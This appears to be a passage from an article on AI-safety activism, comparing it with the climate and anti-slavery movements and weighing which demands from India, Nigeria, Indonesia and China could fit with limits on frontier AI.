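Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's main lesson is to combine many tactics with one goal. Some climate groups hold mass protests, while others buy shares in energy companies or work for green candidates. They disagree about much, but all want to limit warming. Screenwriters, residents near data centres and safety researchers share no such goal on AI. Rogers suggested that these groups meet regularly to look for one, but wondered whether they would find it.

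She also thinks confrontational groups can help moderate ones by drawing attention to an issue, as Insulate Britain's road blockades did for home insulation, but can damage everyone's reputation if they turn violent. Leicht accepts that they can help, but only where the public can easily tell the two kinds of group apart. He doubts the public could do this with AI groups, because the same donors often fund both kinds.

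Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly while allies worked inside parliament. Even so, the campaigners won the ban on the trade only in 1807, 20 years after they formed their committee.

### What people in hopeful countries might ask for

A movement in India, Nigeria or Indonesia would be unlikely to start by asking for less AI. It might ask for access to the technology, a say over the rules or protection for workers. Some of these demands are more compatible than others with limits on frontier AI.

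The demand for access to AI is the hardest to combine with a pause. People who campaign for affordable AI tools in clinics will not readily march to stop companies from building better ones. But the two goals conflict only in part, because a halt to training the largest new models would leave existing tools in use. Public computing centres would not undermine a limit either. A regional pool of a few thousand chips can run models for hospitals and schools, while leading developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands. Still, people would have to believe that the limit was not a way to keep them behind, and Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping shows how easily they could suspect that it was.

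A share in rule-making is about who decides, so it is compatible with either strict or weak rules. It could help a treaty by making it look less like a Western project. It could also weaken one, because governments that put capacity-building first may use their seats to direct money and attention to that instead. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that he could not expect a solution to benefit people like him if they had no voice in it. Foreign organisers who arrive with a ready-made demand for a pause would immediately face that objection.

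Workers' demands mostly affect how companies use AI. Higher pay for Kenyan data workers would add a little to a developer's costs but hardly slow it down. A rule requiring employers to negotiate before replacing staff could reduce sales of AI products, which help pay for larger models. Filipino call-centre workers have reason to want international rules, because foreign clients can move their business to a country that gives workers less protection. But those rules would cover employment and would not limit which models a laboratory in California may train.

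Demands for testing and liability most directly support limits on frontier AI. If a Nigerian bank or an Indian hospital relies on a foreign model, its customers or patients have reason to want independent tests, rapid accident reports and compensation for harm. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would need the same inspectors and reporting systems, so organisers could build support for part of a frontier agreement without persuading anyone that AI is bad.

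### Organising in China

A Chinese branch of PauseAI would be close to impossible. China's only legal trade unions belong to a federation under the Communist Party. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have had to register with the police and find an approved Chinese sponsor before working in the country. Anyone who organised a national campaign to slow AI would be opposing a government priority and could face prosecution. Contact with foreign activists would increase that risk.

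Chinese officials sometimes give way when a grievance is local and material and no lasting organisation is behind it. In 2007, residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it elsewhere. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained publicly that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their work. Protests against a Chinese data centre could win concessions, but they would not amount to a movement for a treaty.

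Chinese scientists have more room than the public to raise concerns about AI. Da Rui and Fournes note that leading Chinese researchers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed joint statements with Western colleagues about catastrophic risks. A Communist Party meeting in 2024 called for systems to oversee AI safety, and a Chinese governance framework added loss of control to its list of risks in 2025. Chinese experts can therefore raise these dangers with officials, much as ControlAI does with lawmakers, but without a public campaign behind them.

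PauseAI lists "West pauses, China wins" among the ways its movement could fail. To prevent this, it proposes to ask only for a binding treaty, never for a Western pause, and to collect evidence that people in the main countries would rather their governments cooperate. In China, that evidence would have to come from surveys, and respondents may hide their doubts.
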